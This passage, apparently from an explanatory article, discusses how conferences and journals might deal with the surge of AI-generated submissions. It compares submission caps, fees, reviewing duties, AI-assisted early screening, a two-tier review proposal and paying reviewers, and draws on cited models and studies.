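N₁ is the number of papers someone can submit alone, and N∞ is the most anyone can submit, however many co-authors they have. If N₁ is 2 and N∞ is 20, a paper with five authors counts as 0.49 toward each author's limit, so an author could submit four such papers.

The formula relies on a model, supported by earlier surveys, of how readers divide credit. In that model, the lead author of a five-author paper gets about 0.44 of the credit. Ten padded papers under equal division would therefore earn the lead author 4.4 papers' worth of credit, while four under Shah's rule would earn only 1.75, less than the two the author could have written alone. If a university counts papers and ignores the number of authors, padding would still benefit the author.

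None of these caps stops an author from sending extra papers elsewhere. The political science journal encourages this, hoping that authors will choose journals that suit the papers better. The US National Institutes of Health can limit a researcher to six grant applications a year because it receives them all. But the public health researcher Meg Patterson points out, in Texas A&M's *Researchers propose two-tier system for AI-era peer review* (2026), that there are thousands of journals and no way to track what each receives.

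STOC combines its cap with measures meant to discourage people from submitting work they don't understand. For the 2027 conference, authors must give their names, agree to have every submission published and send in a video explaining the paper. Reviewers may watch the video if they suspect that the authors don't understand their result. The organisers call these measures experiments.

Removing anonymity makes it easier for reviewers to favour well-known authors. ICLR avoids some of this problem by hiding names during review and revealing them afterwards, even for rejected papers, so authors still have to put their names to whatever they submit.

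### Fees and duties to review

A fee gives authors a reason to submit only papers with a reasonable chance of acceptance. Shah cites a $100 submission fee at IJCAI-ECAI 2026, a large AI conference. The effect would depend on how the paper was made, since $100 is more than six times the cost of generating a paper with The AI Scientist but only 9% of the cost of each FARS paper. A company would barely notice the fee, but a student in a poor country might not be able to pay it. Waiving it for an author's first paper would help, though a prolific author might then avoid the fee by finding a new colleague to be first author.

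Conferences can instead ask authors to do as much reviewing as their submissions need. ICLR required one author of each 2026 submission to review at least three papers, unless none of its authors had published at a leading conference or in an equivalent journal. Arbuzov and colleagues report that about a fifth of submissions came without a reviewer. Each submission used about four reviews, so the minimum of three would have been too low even if every submission had come with a reviewer.

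ICML requires anyone named on four or more papers to serve as a reviewer or organiser, and may desk-reject all of a person's papers if they neglect the work. AISTATS requires every submission to provide a reviewer, and accepts people with the experience of a second-year doctoral student. These rules increase the number of reviewers, but the additional reviewers may be less able to recognise an idea that somebody else has already published.

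These duties take productive authors' time, not their money, so they are easier on poorly funded researchers than a fee is. Their main weakness is that a conference can much more easily make people submit a review than make them think about the paper. ICLR's duty was in force in 2026, when a detector classified a fifth of its reviews as fully AI-generated. In the model, more reviewers should lower κ, but a reluctant reviewer may have little reason to do more than skim.

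### Early screening and two tiers

Editors who screen papers early leave reviewers with more time for the rest. The difficulty, as with Munger's desk rejections, is deciding what to screen for. Arbuzov and colleagues propose giving every paper a little attention and only the most promising ones a full review. Out of 1,000 submissions:

1. An AI reviewer turns back 200 that are badly written or have basic errors of reasoning. It doesn't judge the ideas.
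2. For each of the other 800, AI drafts a short summary in a fixed format, and the authors correct it. Each reader ranks ten summaries, and 20 readers rank each paper. The best 300 go through.
3. Three reviewers read each of these 300 papers in full and check that it delivers what the summary promised. The conference accepts 245.

The people who submit papers also do the reading, so the number of readers grows with the number of submissions. Each submission takes 3.4 hours of people's time instead of six. In the simulation, papers ranked between the top 3% and the top 10% had a 95.5% chance of acceptance, compared with 74% under the present system. But Arbuzov and colleagues assumed that a conference learns as much from the ranking of a summary as from a full review. When they made the rankings three times as noisy, the chance of acceptance fell to 86%, still higher than under the present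 system.

Mistakes that all the readers share are a bigger worry than random ones. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, reviewers overrated AI-generated ideas until they saw the results, and 20 readers with the same bias would not correct each other. The authors' summaries would at least include a claimed result, and the full reviews would catch some false claims, but a trivial idea with a good summary could still get through.

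With early screening, some authors would also lose feedback they get now. A paper rejected in the first two stages would get an AI report and perhaps a rough ranking, but no written review by a person. Authors without experienced colleagues would miss the human review most.

Patterson and Jay Maddock, both at Texas A&M University, proposed a different split in December 2026. AI would review simpler studies, such as one-off surveys and systematic reviews of earlier research, and a journal would publish these in a companion title or label them as AI-reviewed. People would review experiments, studies that follow participants over time and other complex work, and would check a random sample of the AI-reviewed papers.

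Patterson accepts that the first tier would rank lower, and wants promotion committees to see the difference. This might work quite well in public health, where a trial takes months and needs real patients, so the type of study still gives some indication of the effort behind it. In machine learning, an agent can run experiments overnight, and the student's image classifier would go to human reviewers. But a survey that revealed an unexpected outbreak would start in the lower tier.

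The proposal could even increase the number of papers, because it would give authors an easier route to publish simple studies, which agents can easily produce. Texas A&M quotes Patterson as responding that such papers are already flooding journals and that two tiers would contain them. Containing them would protect human reviewers' time, but readers would still have more papers to sort through.

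### Paying for careful reviews and counting fewer papers

A journal could also pay reviewers or give them formal credit. In Liu and colleagues' model, a reward for careful reviewing breaks the loop if it is greater than γ + κ, which is 1 in the example above. Skimming is then never the better choice for a reviewer, however many authors are acceptance-seeking. The journal could instead pay experts to assess a random share of papers carefully and decide whether to accept them. In the same example, that share would have to be more than half.

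Some of these payments could be temporary. Once enough reviewers are careful and enough authors have responded, each group gives the other a reason to continue. If the payments end before then, both groups gradually return to their earlier behavior.

Paying every reviewer would be expensive. At an assumed $50 an hour, six hours of reviewing would cost $300 per paper, or about $9 million for NeurIPS 2026. If authors' fees covered this, the poorest authors would again have the most trouble paying. Paying per review would also encourage people to write more reviews faster. Liu and colleagues would pay only for checks that somebody else has confirmed, but confirming them takes more expert time. They also propose professional recognition instead of money, but they haven't tested either.

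All these measures leave authors with the same reasons to publish as much as possible. Under Whiting's proposal, candidates for promotion would submit three to five articles and the committee would ignore the rest, so authors would have less reason to send extra papers to any journal. The extra submissions to *Organization Science* from schools that seem to reward publication suggest that such rewards affect how much people submit.

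Judging by the model, the committee must reward better papers more as well as care less about publication. In Liu and colleagues' numerical example, halving the value of an acceptance removes any advantage of exploratory research, even when every review is careful, because the alternative still takes fewer resources and a rejection matters less than it did. The calculation assumes that authors keep submitting at the same rate, which Whiting's rule is meant to change.

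The rule would work only if committees read the chosen papers closely. If they judged the papers by the names of the journals, authors would have even more reason to send everything to the most famous journals first, and those journals would need more reviewers.
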